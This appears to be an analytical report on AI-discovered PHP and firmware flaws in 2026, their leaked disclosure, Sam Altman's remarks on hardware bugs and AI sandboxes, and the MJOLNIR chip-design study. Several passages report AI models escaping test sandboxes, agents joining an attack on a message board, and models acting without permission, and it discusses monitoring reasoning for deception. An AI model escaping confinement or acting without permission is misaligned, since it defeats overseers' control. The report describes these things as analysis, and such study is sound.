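AI tools had examined the same code before Calif did. The Foundation scanned PHP with Anthropic's Claude Mythos earlier in 2026, but says it did not understand the full danger until August. Calif did not expect to find anything critical because, it said, "everyone and every lab" had already run extensive AI-assisted audits. Calif's own PHP research earlier that year had looked for a different kind of bug and found nothing that an attacker could exploit by default.

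Calif audited PHP as part of a programme that pairs OpenAI's models with human security engineers to find and repair flaws in open-source software. OpenAI had announced the programme on 22 June in *Patch the Planet* (2026). The audit began on 30 July. Calif dates its discovery to 1 August, when questions based on Esser's old findings led to the first pieces of an attack on WordPress. The firm then found two better variants. On 11 August its researcher Ryan A reported to PHP's security team that an attacker could run code remotely through the fault the developers had noticed in 2024.

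OpenAI reported the same underlying fault on the same day, independently, according to the Foundation. Wiz reported further ways to attack it on 24 August, and OpenAI reported more on 18 September. PHP's advisory credits all three companies.

### How much of the work was AI's

The companies disagreed about what the discovery proved. OpenAI presented it as evidence that AI can catch flaws of this scale before criminals do. According to Constantin, Calif said that knowing PHP's history had mattered more than the model, and that no model could yet find every bug from simple prompts. Each company praised what it sells, which is models for OpenAI and researchers' judgement for Calif.

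The order of events gives Calif some support. Earlier AI-assisted audits had missed the danger, and Calif found it within days of asking about Esser's work. But human knowledge had not been enough either. Esser's findings had been public for 22 years, and PHP's own experts looked at the fault in 2024 but could not work out an attack. The people seem to have known where to look, and the model made it practical to search there thoroughly. Wiz also found both flaws separately, using its own Atlas system, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-5.6 Sol, so Calif's insight was probably not the only way to find them.

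Calif said it used only generally available models and no special tools. This is in tension with Krazit (2026), *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, which describes a programme that gave open-source projects access to restricted cybersecurity models. If Calif is right, attackers could have used the same model, although they would have had to get past OpenAI's filters on hacking work in its public products.

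The headline of Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* credited researchers using AI with needing only two weeks to build exploits for a bug that was two years old and had "stumped human developers". The two weeks are about right for the first flaw, since Calif took 12 days from the start of its audit to its report. The rest needs correcting:

- The bug was much older than two years. That is how long PHP's developers had known of the fault, while Wiz thought the flaws had existed for more than a decade.
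- The developers were stuck mainly on how to repair the fault. They had looked for a way to exploit it, but they had not spent two years trying.
- The dates do not show that the second flaw went from discovery to exploit equally fast.

Even with these corrections, it was fast work on code that specialists had examined for years.

### Ten weeks of repairs

Fixing the flaws took far longer than finding them. PHP's developers released the patches 71 days after Calif's report, within Project Zero's usual 90-day deadline. Both flaws were in parts of PHP that almost every request uses, and the developers had to fix them without slowing PHP down or breaking software built on it. OpenAI likewise attributed the delay to major changes in PHP's engine, according to Tom's Hardware.

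The Foundation made the repair the top priority for everyone it paid to work on security, and they eventually worked through weekends and around the clock. In its statement of 21 October, also titled *Patch the Planet*, OpenAI says it led a coalition to prepare for the disclosure, in which PHP's maintainers were in charge of the fixes and partners such as Wiz and the internet company Cloudflare helped prepare protections.

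While the developers worked on the repair, they also had to deal with many other reports. A week before the patches came out, Alexandre Daubois, a member of PHP's security team, described the load in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (2026). Since 1 July the team had published 15 CVEs and closed 106 reports that did not describe a vulnerability, duplicated another report or could not be reproduced, and it still had a backlog.

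Daubois explained that AI tools have made reports much easier to write but no easier to check. A team member has to try to reproduce each problem, and ruling out a false one takes as long as confirming a real one. Some reporters send in raw, untested model output, or bury a simple problem in a long, dramatic text. Daubois asked reporters to reproduce the problem themselves before reporting it and to explain what an attacker would gain from it, but he did not want to ban AI-written reports.

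The team also uses AI. OpenAI gave the team access to Daybreak Red, a service restricted to approved defenders, which helps test whether a claimed attack works and groups reports that have the same cause. A person still decides every case and writes or reviews every patch. That is sensible for code this widely used, but it limits how much the team can do, because few developers know PHP's engine well enough to repair it, and they have to divide their time between reports and repairs.

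### The leak and the early release

PHP planned to publish the patches on Thursday 22 October, and security companies were keeping the flaws secret until then. Krazit explains that current models can produce exploits for newly discovered flaws so quickly that even a short gap between news of a flaw and its fix is risky.

The plan failed on Tuesday 20 October, when the two CVE numbers began to circulate online around 15:00 UTC. Threat Landscape's *PHP Core RCEs CVE-2026-109618 and CVE-2026-109619 Leak Early* (2026) traces the leak to a post on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. The post, since removed, cited a "reliable source" for an upcoming announcement of two PHP flaws with the maximum severity score of 10. A post on X then added the CVE numbers and claimed that the flaws affected every version since PHP 5. The security firm watchTowr confirmed later that day that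 the flaws were real.

According to Threat Landscape, these first posts covered how serious the flaws were but not how they worked. Attackers could still learn from them that PHP's core contained something worth finding. The older clues were also public, and Calif had needed only days to turn Esser's findings into the beginnings of an attack.

PHP brought the release forward by about a day. EconoTimes' *PHP’s Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026) cites a joint statement from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, that the release came at 13:40 UTC on Wednesday 21 October, less than 23 hours after the leak. The patched versions were PHP 8.5.12, 8.4.27, 8.3.36 and 8.2.35. Four minutes after the release, WordPress published *Critical PHP Security Release* (2026), which urged site owners to act immediately.

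Many website operators could not update PHP easily. Operators usually install it as a ready-made package for their operating system, and EconoTimes reports that a volunteer, Ondřej Surý, prepared such packages after the date changed. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes operators spending the day working out whether they ran PHP at all, where to get the right package and how to tell whether it had installed.

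### Shutdowns and attacks

Some operators acted before the patch was available. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to prepare to update immediately and to consider taking offline any system they could not fix straight away. CERT-EU, which protects the EU's own institutions, also advised taking systems offline. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, called for immediate patching in an alert on 21 October.

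Greig reports that companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline that Wednesday, and cites a notice from Rijkswaterstaat, the Dutch agency responsible for roads and waterways. Scribner reports dozens of brief shutdowns. The estimates differ so much that they give only a rough idea of the scale, but even hundreds would be a tiny fraction of the millions of sites that use PHP. Most of the shutdowns were precautions, and Popular AI (2026) notes in *PHP2Shell* that they do not show that anyone had hacked those sites.

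*PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (Arghire, 2026) reports that several security companies recorded attempts to exploit the flaws before the patches came out, and that demonstration exploits were appearing by the time they did. InfoQ reports that Amazon recorded an attempt on about 17 October, four days before the release.

Amazon's date falls three days before the leak, so the Hacker News post cannot have prompted that attempt. Whoever made it may have found the flaw independently, heard about it privately, or been involved in the preparations and running a test. OpenAI said that, to its knowledge, AI had found the flaws before attackers did. The attempt does not contradict this, since Calif had reported the first flaw in August, but it suggests that the secret was no longer safe by mid-October.

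These records do not show whether anyone had rebuilt a complete, working attack before the patches were available, because sensors also record failed attempts. On 22 October, Fadilpašić (2026), in *PHP releases emergency fixes*, reported active exploitation and said that some of the world's biggest websites had described being targeted, which does not mean they were breached. Scribner wrote the same day that many organisations had so far avoided serious harm. The danger continued after the patches were released, because attackers can compare the old and new code to find what changed, and AI makes that comparison easier.

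### The argument over the disclosure

Krazit considered the discovery a model of how researchers and AI companies can work together, but the process broke down "at the moment of truth". The PHP Foundation publicly accused Chainguard, which supplies secured versions of open-source software, of breaking the embargo, the agreement to keep the flaws secret. *PHP Foundation Says Chainguard Broke Security Embargo Ahead of Emergency Patches* (Gooding, 2026) describes the dispute.

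In Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*, the person behind the forum post said they had not known about the restrictions and that the post had "clearly backfired in a pretty wild fashion". This explains why the information became public but not how it reached them. Their post cited a source, so someone who knew about the flaws had probably shared the information, but that does not show the source worked for Chainguard.

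The leak exposed a weakness in the plan. Cloud companies and security firms needed advance warning to prepare protections for customers who would be slow to update, but each extra organisation added people who could leak the details. Telling fewer organisations might have prevented the leak, though it would have left more websites unprotected on the day.

OpenAI responded with a five-stage plan, based on its experience with PHP, for handling serious flaws that AI finds. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the plan lets a project's maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first. The maintainers know the software best, but in PHP's case the decision would have added work for a team already short of time, and a recipient could still have broken the agreement.

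The criticism that PHP's developers waited too long is harder to answer, and the Foundation largely accepts it. If the developers had agreed on a fix after the 2024 audit, the 2026 leak would have revealed much less.

### More flaws in November

Another PHP flaw that could let attackers run code remotely, CVE-2026-115560, became public two days after the October patches. It was in the feature that tracks file upload progress. It seems to be the flaw that *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug* (Fadilpašić, 2026) described on 26 October, when PHP was not planning an emergency patch. On the morning of 19 November, almost four weeks after the flaw became public, *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (Arghire, 2026) reported that a fix was still to come.

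Later that day PHP released patches for seven critical flaws that could let an attacker run code on a server. One of them resulted from an incomplete repair in October, according to *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026). Operators who had taken their sites offline in October and updated promptly therefore had to update again.

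## What Altman said in October 2026

Altman gave his warning about hardware at Stanford Graduate School of Business on 22 October, the day after the PHP patches came out. He discussed sandboxes at length on a podcast released a week later. In the published accounts of both conversations, he was talking about hardware-level bugs that models may find in future, though his warning has circulated as a claim that models are already finding them.

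### The two conversations

Altman was answering a question at Stanford about the potential risks of AI. Dellinger (2026), in *Sam Altman*, quotes several of his remarks in English but not the one about hardware. That remark appears in Spanish translation in RT en Español's *Ni siquiera sé qué palabra lo describe* (2026). RT is a Russian state broadcaster, so its selection of alarming quotations from an American executive calls for some caution. But its translation matches Dellinger's English wherever the two overlap, and EconoTimes' *Altman Says AI May Find Hardware Bugs, and Patching May Not Suffice* (2026) also reports that Altman brought up hardware.

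The podcast was Cheeky Pint, hosted by John Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe. The 53-minute episode came out on 29 October and includes nearly seven minutes on sandboxes. *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* is the show's own English transcript. 虎嗅网's *OpenAI创始人奥特曼谈Codex宕机、Token计费争议与多智能体算力竞赛* (2026) is an edited Chinese translation that covers the exchanges about hardware and sandboxes.

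The translation sometimes makes Altman sound more certain than he was. When he talked about rewriting all the software that computers and networks run on, he said in English "now maybe soon you can", but in the Chinese version he says that people will soon be able to. The translation is therefore a better guide to his arguments than to how confident he was in them.

### Hardware-level bugs

Altman began his argument at Stanford with Claude Mythos. According to RT en Español, he thought many people had wrongly assumed that the vulnerabilities found at that time were all that existed, or all that models would ever find. He expected models to keep improving and to find "errores de locos" (roughly, "crazy bugs") outside the normal threat model, the assumptions about attackers' abilities that defenders use to decide what to guard against. His example was "cosas descabelladas a nivel de hardware,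 lo que sea" ("wild things at the hardware level, whatever"). The "whatever" suggests that hardware was only one possible example.

He also used the word "insane" on the podcast, but to describe how a plan to write a whole new software stack would have seemed two years earlier.

He was more guarded about hardware on the podcast. In 虎嗅网's translation, he attributes the worry to security experts, many of whom are no longer sure that the assumptions behind their threat models hold. Existing defences can still work if hardware flaws remain difficult to exploit. But if AI began using physics that people do not yet fully understand to find new kinds of flaw deep in the hardware, nobody could say what would happen. Rowhammer is a partial precedent, but people discovered it without AI, and it involved no new physics.

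| Account | Occasion | How it words the hardware claim |
|---|---|---|
| RT en Español | Stanford | Models will be able to find such bugs |
| EconoTimes | Stanford | Models "could surface hardware weaknesses" |
| 虎嗅网 | Podcast | If AI finds such flaws, nobody knows what will follow |

All three versions support reading the claim as a prediction. One weakness in the Stanford evidence is that the future tense is RT's wording, and the quotation from Altman begins only at "find". But a prediction fits the rest of his answer, in which he complained that people had ignored what models were going to find.

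Altman may also have known of undisclosed hardware flaws. OpenAI had known about the first PHP flaw for weeks before the public did, and chipmakers kept Meltdown and Spectre private for even longer. Someone who had agreed to keep a flaw secret might well describe its discovery as a future possibility. On the podcast, Altman readily confirmed that OpenAI had more mathematical results than the 700 proofs it had published, but he made no similar statement about hardware. This is only weak evidence that he knew of no such flaws, because disclosing an unpatched chip flaw, unlike disclosing a proof, could endanger millions of people.

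The least likely interpretation is that Altman meant publicly known hardware flaws. He named none in any of these accounts, and his examples on the two occasions (the discoveries of the Mythos period and the PHP flaws) mainly or entirely involved software.

If the claim is a prediction, the public record can show how plausible it is but cannot yet refute it. A lack of known cases would be strong evidence against a claim that models are already finding these bugs, but much weaker evidence against a claim that they will.

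### Sandboxes

It was Collison who brought up pessimism about sandboxes. In 虎嗅网's translation, he told Altman that people he had spoken to at OpenAI and similar organisations generally doubted they could confine a model. He had assumed that with enough effort someone could build the equivalent of a maximum-security prison, and he wanted to know why they disagreed.

Altman replied that today's sandboxes could be much better and that improving them was a central task. But he asked whether anyone would really trust a sandbox to hold an AI a million times more intelligent than the best human security experts, especially one that could discover scientific principles unknown to people. This concern is connected to his warning about hardware bugs, because sandbox designers can block only the escape routes they can imagine, and those would not include a hardware flaw based on unfamiliar physics.

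Collison suggested using the models themselves to build better sandboxes. Altman answered that sandboxes would work up to a certain stage. After that, developers could also monitor a model by reading its written reasoning and examining its neural network's activity for signs of deception. Eventually they would need to be very confident that the model was aligned, meaning it would carry out its operator's real intentions and always leave people in control of the future. They could ask a perfectly trustworthy model to build a stronger sandbox, but they would already have to trust the model completely to believe that the sandbox could contain it.

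That reasoning works for a model that builds its own sandbox, though a model trustworthy enough to do that would hardly need one. It is less convincing if developers use a model they trust to build sandboxes for models they don't trust, which may be closer to what Collison meant.

Collison also asked whether developers could give models competing incentives so that they would monitor each other. Altman thought this was promising and guessed that teams of agents might differ from single agents in alignment as well as ability. The Hugging Face attack is a reason for caution, since most of the agents active on the message board joined in. But nobody had given those agents a reason to oppose each other, so the attack did not test Collison's idea.

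Altman had made a stronger claim about existing models earlier in the month. He told Vanity Fair on 5 October that models were now intelligent enough to escape from sandboxes and break into systems, according to 赵's Chinese-language account, *Altman深度访谈*. He also said that OpenAI had previously tested models for safety only after training, but now monitored them during training too. The escapes of July and September support his claim. The warning that models are becoming hard to confine is a fair summary of what he said over the month, but on the podcast he was mostly discussing a system far beyond any that exists.

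### The PHP flaws

Collison opened the podcast by asking why it had taken so long to find the PHP flaws. Altman asked whether he meant "the 20 years" or "the last few months", and Collison meant the latter. Altman said that the models were still improving quickly and that people "just hadn't really used them to go look at everything out there". He expected that as more people did so, they would find many more serious vulnerabilities than even pessimists had predicted.

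His second reason is probably true of most software, but it does not fit PHP well. Earlier AI-assisted audits missed the danger that Calif later found, so the delay seems to have had more to do with how people searched than with whether they searched.

When Collison asked about progress in defence, Altman was not ready to declare victory over the PHP flaws and thought more trouble might follow. But in 虎嗅网's translation, he said the first day went much better than the worst outcome he had imagined. He said he had heard from many companies that used OpenAI's models to build patches and defences. Some took their services offline for an hour, used the models to scan for the problem and install a fix, then went back online.

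Altman was publicly retelling stories from OpenAI's own customers, so they probably lean towards the successes. His caution proved justified in November, when PHP needed patches for more critical flaws.

### Leaders who moved on after Mythos

At Stanford, Altman mainly complained about the leaders of organisations. He recalled the alarm over Mythos in the spring and acknowledged that people had patched some bugs. But he said they "didn't really intuit the exponential" (quoted by Dellinger), meaning they didn't grasp how fast the models would improve. He thought "most organizational leaders have somewhat moved on", while "the models have kept going". According to RT en Español, he made an exception for the people directly responsible for computer security, who were still worried.

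He repeated the message to businesses the following week. Nagraj (2026), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman urges companies to focus on AI security threat*, reported on 27 October that he had called on companies to guard against threats from AI. The article also reported that customers had adopted GPT-6 faster than any earlier OpenAI model.

The accounts of the Stanford talk include no evidence of how many leaders had lost interest. PHP's emergency partly supports Altman. The businesses that depended on PHP had left its repair to a small team short of time and money, even after Mythos had shown what was coming. But government agencies and security companies reacted within hours, which suggests they had not lost interest.

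Dellinger objected more to Altman making the complaint than to the complaint itself. The Hugging Face attack had shown that OpenAI's own security was inadequate. Dellinger also suspected that Altman had played down the danger earlier because a fuller warning might have led to calls for a halt while OpenAI was preparing to go public. Altman told Vanity Fair that the company was in no hurry to do so.

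These criticisms are fair, but Altman may still be right about other organisations. OpenAI's experience arguably illustrates what he described, since its staff fixed the problem they could see and resumed testing, and the agents got out again a few days later.

Altman proposed to "completely switch the defense model" and use the same AI technology as a "new kind of defense shield". Dellinger compared this to an arms dealer supplying both sides. OpenAI would profit if companies followed Altman's advice, whether or not the advice is good.

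### Whether training models to hack was a mistake

On the podcast, Collison asked whether "the cyber RL", meaning reinforcement learning on cybersecurity tasks, had been a mistake. He noted that the models' hacking skills had not simply emerged on their own. He compared the situation to a Saturday Night Live joke in which the speakers urge the public to urge them to stop.

Altman said the joke was funny because it was true. He agreed that people could reasonably ask, "who asked for this? Why are you doing this?" But in 虎嗅网's version of the conversation, he never says whether the training was a mistake. He turned instead to one of his main criticisms of the AI industry, that it had not explained why AI's benefits were worth the risks. He said the industry had described a world where people lose their jobs and any say over their future, and where AI is so dangerous that only a surveillance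 state can keep them safe.

He then defended OpenAI's policy of releasing increasingly capable models step by step, which he said was unpopular among people who work on AI safety. Altman considered it the only right course, as long as each release was safe. He saw the alternative as letting a large gap grow between what AI could do and what the public could use. He did not want people to live on a basic income while a small group in San Francisco decided humanity's future.

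This argument is about who should have access to a skill once a model has it, so it does not explain why OpenAI trained its models in hacking. Altman could have defended that training more directly by pointing out that Mythos had become good at finding vulnerabilities without specific training. If that is typical, OpenAI's models would have become capable hackers anyway, though perhaps later. He could also have argued that defenders need models with these skills, as Calif did when it audited PHP.

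### What was new in October

Hardware seems to be the newest part of Altman's warnings. From July to early October, his public statements on security were mainly about software flaws, escaped models and how fast OpenAI should move.

He had talked about sandbox escapes since July, when he described the Hugging Face attack on the investment podcast Invest Like the Best. 虎嗅网's *Sam Altman谈Kimi发布、蒸馏与AI安全* (2026) reports that he compared the attack to science fiction and said he had never felt the seriousness of an AI safety incident so directly. The risk that competitors might copy OpenAI's models by training on their output was not among his ten biggest worries. At that point he presented the escape as a problem engineers could work on. OpenAI had paused training to rethink its sandboxes, and he wanted to adjust the pace of development so that society had time to strengthen its defences.

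The "missteps" Altman admitted to Time magazine in the summer were in OpenAI's choice of products and in pretraining, the first and largest stage of a model's training. His admission is easy to misread because the headline of iPhone in Canada's *Sam Altman Admits OpenAI Stumbled as Rogue AI Agents Escaped Test Sandbox* (2026) links it to the escapes.

Altman's tone became more serious in September. In an interview with Axios (2026) on 2 September, the day before OpenAI released Astra, he predicted that the next generation of models would be "sobering for everybody". Two weeks later, Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reported his view that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast the company moved. At Salesforce's Dreamforce conference, he called fears about AI's power justified. Constantin's *“The world is right to be afraid,”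 Sam Altman says* (2026) reported that he also argued that a company's commitment to safety should not depend on what its rivals do.

In early October, Altman began asking the public to accept some harm in order to have AI at all, as Wheatley (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says people need to accept 'some bad things'*. In the Vanity Fair interview, he applied the idea to cybersecurity. According to 赵, he predicted that open models, which anyone can download and run, would bring a "tsunami" of cyberattacks. He still supported open models because they keep AI from belonging to a few companies or governments, and he thought society would have to accept some quite serious incidents in return. He pointed out that aeroplanes still crash despite strict regulation, and said that political institutions, not technology companies alone, should decide how much risk was acceptable.

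OpenAI had stopped the release of Astra 6.1 because it failed the company's safety requirements. In the same interview, Altman said that a year earlier a developer could reasonably have released a slightly unsafe model and expected nothing terrible to happen, but that this was no longer true. The next day, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents of rogue AI models* (Constantin, 2026) reported that he had promised to reveal more cases in which models had acted without permission. He said that none was as severe as those already public.

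Altman's view of fixing systems changed the most. In July he had hoped a slower pace would give people time to fix theirs. At Stanford he no longer thought "we're going to be able to just patch all the bugs". When Collison suggested on the podcast that the underlying design of software might have to change as well, Altman replied, "That seems to me what needs to happen."

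## Public evidence that AI finds hardware-level bugs

AI has found previously unknown flaws in a chip's design, but there is little public evidence of this. In the clearest case, from November 2026, AI agents found five flaws in the design of an open-source security chip. There are more published cases in firmware. None of these cases matches the wild hardware flaws that Altman predicted at Stanford. But chipmakers often keep serious flaws secret for months, so this is only weak evidence against him.

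### Five flaws in a chip design

Engineers write a chip's logic as register-transfer level (RTL) code, which describes how data moves between parts of the circuit. Other software then turns the RTL into a layout for the factory. A language model can read RTL much as it reads a program. A mistake in the RTL becomes a hardware-level bug in every copy of the chip the factory makes.

In *MJOLNIR* (2026), MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues used AI agents to search the code of three open-source projects that build roots of trust. A root of trust is a chip, or part of one, that checks a computer's software as it starts and guards its most sensitive keys. Four of the five authors did the work while at Google.

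Their system, MJOLNIR, divides the job among several agents. One reads the project's documents and summarises how the design should behave. Others examine one file each and report possible flaws. A reviewer agent then tries to reject each report, and must assume that any code it cannot find is safe. If a report survives, another agent writes a test that triggers the flaw in the project's own simulator or test system. The reviewer then checks that the test exercises the real design. An automatic check also rejects the test if the agent changed anything except test code, because the agent could otherwise introduce the flaw itself.

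People wrote a short description of each project's likely attackers and what it must protect, and chose which files to scan. The agents then did the searching and testing, and people judged the results.

MacDonald and colleagues scanned five sets of code once each with Gemini 3.8 Flash, a Google model they chose partly for its low price.

| Code scanned | Layer | Flaws reported | Confirmed by maintainers as real and new |
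|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTitan, Earl Grey chip design | Silicon design | 5 | 5 |
| OpenTitan, early boot code | Firmware | 3 | 3 |
| Caliptra, controller boot code and messaging | Firmware | 10 | 9 |
| Caliptra, code that issues device identities | Firmware | 0 | 0 |
| OpenPRoT, platform services | Firmware | 11 | 10 |

The first row is the strongest public evidence for Altman's claim. OpenTitan's technology ships in Chromebooks, and Earl Grey is its stand-alone security chip. The scan covered about 23,500 lines of the design and cost $146. The agents reproduced all five flaws in simulation.

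MacDonald and colleagues counted a flaw as confirmed if it let an attacker defeat one of the project's security goals, or if the design lacked a safeguard that the project requires. Nobody had to demonstrate an attack on a physical chip, and the agents never worked on one. The simulations covered only individual parts of Earl Grey. MacDonald and colleagues withheld identifying details while the projects work on fixes, so outsiders cannot judge how serious the five flaws are or whether chips already in use contain them.

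Some of the firmware can't be updated after it leaves the factory. The first code that a root of trust runs is usually in read-only memory, which the factory writes once. A flaw in that code is a software bug, but it leaves the device's owner with the same problem as a faulty chip.

### How reliable the findings are

Only two of the 29 reports in the table (about 7 per cent) were false alarms. In one, the agents tested Caliptra's firmware against a software stand-in for the hardware, and the real hardware blocks the access they used.

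In a larger test on another part of Caliptra's firmware, the false-alarm rate depended heavily on who was judging. Caliptra's maintainers labelled findings without knowing which system had produced them. All 24 of MJOLNIR's findings with Gemini 3.8 Flash counted as real, as did 10 of a sample of 12 with the stronger Gemini 4 Argon and all three with Claude Sonnet 5.5. When a single agent used Flash without MJOLNIR's other stages, between 21 and 33 per cent of its labelled findings were false alarms.

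But when more than one maintainer labelled the same finding, they agreed only 51 per cent of the time, no better than chance. One maintainer rejected 15 of 56 findings and another rejected 32. The maintainers differed mainly over whether a missing safeguard is a bug if an attacker could not exploit it by itself. MacDonald and colleagues settled the disputes themselves, mostly in favour of the findings. MJOLNIR's record with Flash is still perfect without the disputed findings, at 18 out of 18, so the doubt is more about what counts as a security bug than about whether the agents invented findings.

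The paper's headline total of 64 confirmed findings counts some flaws more than once. It includes 37 findings from repeated scans of the same Caliptra firmware, and a flaw is counted again each time another scan finds it. By the paper's approximate matching, the 24 findings with Flash were only 16 different problems. The five flaws in Earl Grey came from one scan, so this double counting does not affect them.

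We don't know how many flaws the agents missed in Earl Grey, but they missed at least half in a test on firmware. For the firmware test, MacDonald and colleagues collected 34 security flaws that Caliptra's developers had fixed after the Gemini models' training data ended, then scanned the code from before the fixes.

| Model | Best single agent | MJOLNIR |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 7 of 34 | 10 of 34 |
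| Gemini 4 Argon | 12 of 34 | 17 of 34 |

With Flash, the agents that read the files flagged 18 of the flaws, but the reviewer wrongly dismissed eight. In this test, using the stronger model helped more than adding MJOLNIR's extra stages. That fits Altman's expectation that better models will keep finding more bugs, but each combination ran only once and results vary a lot between runs. When MacDonald and colleagues scanned one set of firmware five times with Flash, 16 of the 25 problems appeared in only one scan.

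### Tests with planted flaws

Most other research on language models and chip design uses deliberately planted flaws. This makes scoring easier because the researchers already know the answers, but finding a planted flaw is not a new discovery.

In *SecRTL-Bench*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to plant 413 flaws of 31 kinds in real open-source chip components. They confirmed in simulation that each flaw broke a security rule, then had language models detect, locate and repair the flaws. The best model scored 59.83 out of 100, but this score combines all three tasks and is not the percentage of flaws detected. The result suggests that models were still far from dependable on chip designs in late 2026, even when the designs contained confirmed flaws.

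Planted flaws can also make a model look better than it is. MacDonald and colleagues cite research on hacking-competition designs, where models found the planted flaws by comparing versions of the code, without reasoning about security. That method fails on a real design that has had its flaw since the first version.

The field has nevertheless moved quickly. *SV-LLM* (2025) described a group of agents for checking chip designs and a small open model fine-tuned to recognise flaws in RTL. Seventeen months later, MJOLNIR found new flaws using publicly available general-purpose models, and switching it from firmware to chip designs required only different instructions and settings.

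### An 18-year-old flaw in server firmware

The best-known firmware case became public on 22 October, the day Altman spoke at Stanford. It involved a flaw in EDK II, the open-source code that most hardware makers use to build the firmware that starts a computer. According to The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026), an attacker who could reach a machine over the network during startup could run code on it before the operating system loaded. EDK II's maintainers rated the flaw 9.5 out of 10 for severity.

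AI systems at two companies found the flaw independently. Google's firmware security team found it in May with a system built on its Gemini models. Before an engineer looked at any possible flaws, the system compared them, removed duplicates and tested whether an attacker could reach them. The team then showed in a laboratory that the flaw could defeat Secure Boot, a feature meant to stop a computer from starting unapproved software.

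An unreleased Anthropic model found the same flaw in early September from the code alone, without crash reports or testing tools. It also wrote a fix, tests for the fix and rules for detecting attacks. Anthropic's researchers checked this work before sending the fix to EDK II's maintainers. The model therefore did most of the technical work, while Google's engineers seem to have done a larger share of the work in Google's case.

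Human researchers disclosed nine other flaws in the same part of EDK II in January 2024, but this one remained. That part of the code had also lacked a designated maintainer since mid-2023, a shortage of people similar to PHP's.

The flaw is in the firmware driver that lets a machine load its operating system over the network. The chips worked as designed, and EDK II's maintainers could correct the code. But firmware fixes spread slowly, and Anthropic warned on 30 November in *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) that this one could take months to reach machines in use.

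### What chipmakers have reported

In February, Network World (2026) reported on a five-month review by Intel and Google of Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), which protects virtual machines in the cloud even from the company that runs the server. The reviewers found five vulnerabilities and 35 lesser weaknesses, bugs and possible improvements, though this example is less about hardware than it sounds.

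Much of TDX, a feature of Intel's server processors, is a software module that Intel supplies and the processor protects, so the review is best classed with firmware. The two teams used manual review, custom tools and AI-assisted analysis of the code. Because the total combines the flaws found by all three methods, it is impossible to tell from it how many AI found or whether those were important.

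Intel later gained access to Claude Mythos, which Anthropic shares with selected organisations through Project Glasswing. Intel says in *Securing Hardware and Software for the AI Era with Project Glasswing* that it will use the model mainly on drivers and firmware, along with "exploratory work on select hardware". This is only a plan, but it shows that at least one large chipmaker thinks searching its hardware is worth trying.

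Kovacs (2026), in *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday*, counted more than 200 flaws in over 50 advisories from Intel and AMD in November, including critical flaws in TDX software and many in AMD's graphics products. Some had no fix yet. In February, SecurityWeek had counted just over 80 flaws from the two companies. AI-assisted searching may explain part of the difference, but two monthly totals are too few to establish a trend, and most of the flaws that drew attention in November were in software.

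Advisories are an unreliable way to measure AI's contribution because they credit whoever reported the flaw and need not mention the tools used. For example, AMD's *Safe RET Interrupt Vulnerability* (2026) credits Daniël Trujillo, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with reporting a processor-related flaw. The credit doesn't show whether Trujillo used AI.

Flaws that a chipmaker finds itself leave even less public evidence. Intel's *Breaking the Root of Trust* says that the company's own researchers discovered all 21 of the hardware vulnerabilities it dealt with in 2024. Outsiders who earned rewards from Intel that year had found only software and firmware flaws. Intel was advertising its thoroughness, and it contrasted itself with AMD, for which it counted ten hardware flaws discovered by outsiders since 2023. But if most of Intel's hardware flaws are found inside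 the company, most of those found by AI probably will be too, and Intel may never say that AI was involved.

None of the published AI discoveries described here is in microcode, and the EDK II driver flaw is in firmware. None involves Arm, Nvidia, Apple or Qualcomm, so they provide little evidence of how AI performs on those companies' chips. Hundreds of advisories appear each year, so one crediting an AI system could easily have received little attention.

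### Why hardware might suit AI

A processor's manuals run to thousands of pages, and a flaw can arise when two rules conflict and no engineer has compared them. A model can check far more of this documentation against the design than a person could.

MJOLNIR's findings were more reliable when it had such context. OpenTitan's code often stores "true" and "false" as two unusual numbers instead of 1 and 0, so that a single flipped bit cannot turn one into the other. A reader who did not know this might report the code as odd or redundant. When MacDonald and colleagues removed either the description of likely attackers or the agent that had studied the project, the share of MJOLNIR's findings that were real fell from 100 per cent to between 76 and 80 per cent.

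The same study shows that models do not yet use specifications very well. Both Gemini models missed the same ten flaws among those Caliptra's maintainers had fixed without a CVE number. Finding most of these required checking the code against an outside standard or knowing which hardware protections must survive a restart. The agents had no web access, so they may have lacked some of the standards they needed.

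The other advantage is that an AI agent can check its ideas without waiting for a person, using the simulators in which chip designers already test their designs before manufacture. Researchers have long used automatic tools called fuzzers, which run large numbers of test programs on a simulated processor and look for results that differ from those of a trusted reference model. A language model could help judge which tests are worth running.

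However, hardware flaws are often harder to recognise than software flaws. Many software bugs make a program crash, which an automatic tool can easily detect. A security chip that accepts a command from the wrong sender keeps working normally, so the agent has to identify what the chip should have refused and then write a test for that rule.

### Why hardware might resist it

The most valuable designs are secret. Researchers could scan OpenTitan and Caliptra because their designs are published, but Intel, AMD and Apple do not publish the RTL of their main processors. An outside AI company can study only the manuals and the finished chips unless the maker cooperates. The makers can run models on their own designs, but they also have the most to lose if the findings are publicized.

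Larger chips are also harder to check. The scan covered Earl Grey, a small security chip, and a modern server processor is far more complicated. Simulating a whole processor is slow, and simulating only one part may miss flaws that depend on several parts working together.

Some of the most famous hardware flaws would also pass a check against the specification. Meltdown and Spectre leaked data through timing, which the manuals did not guarantee, and Rowhammer depends on electrical effects that RTL does not describe. To find such flaws, a model would have to question what the specification leaves out, and the five flaws in Earl Grey are not evidence that models can do that.

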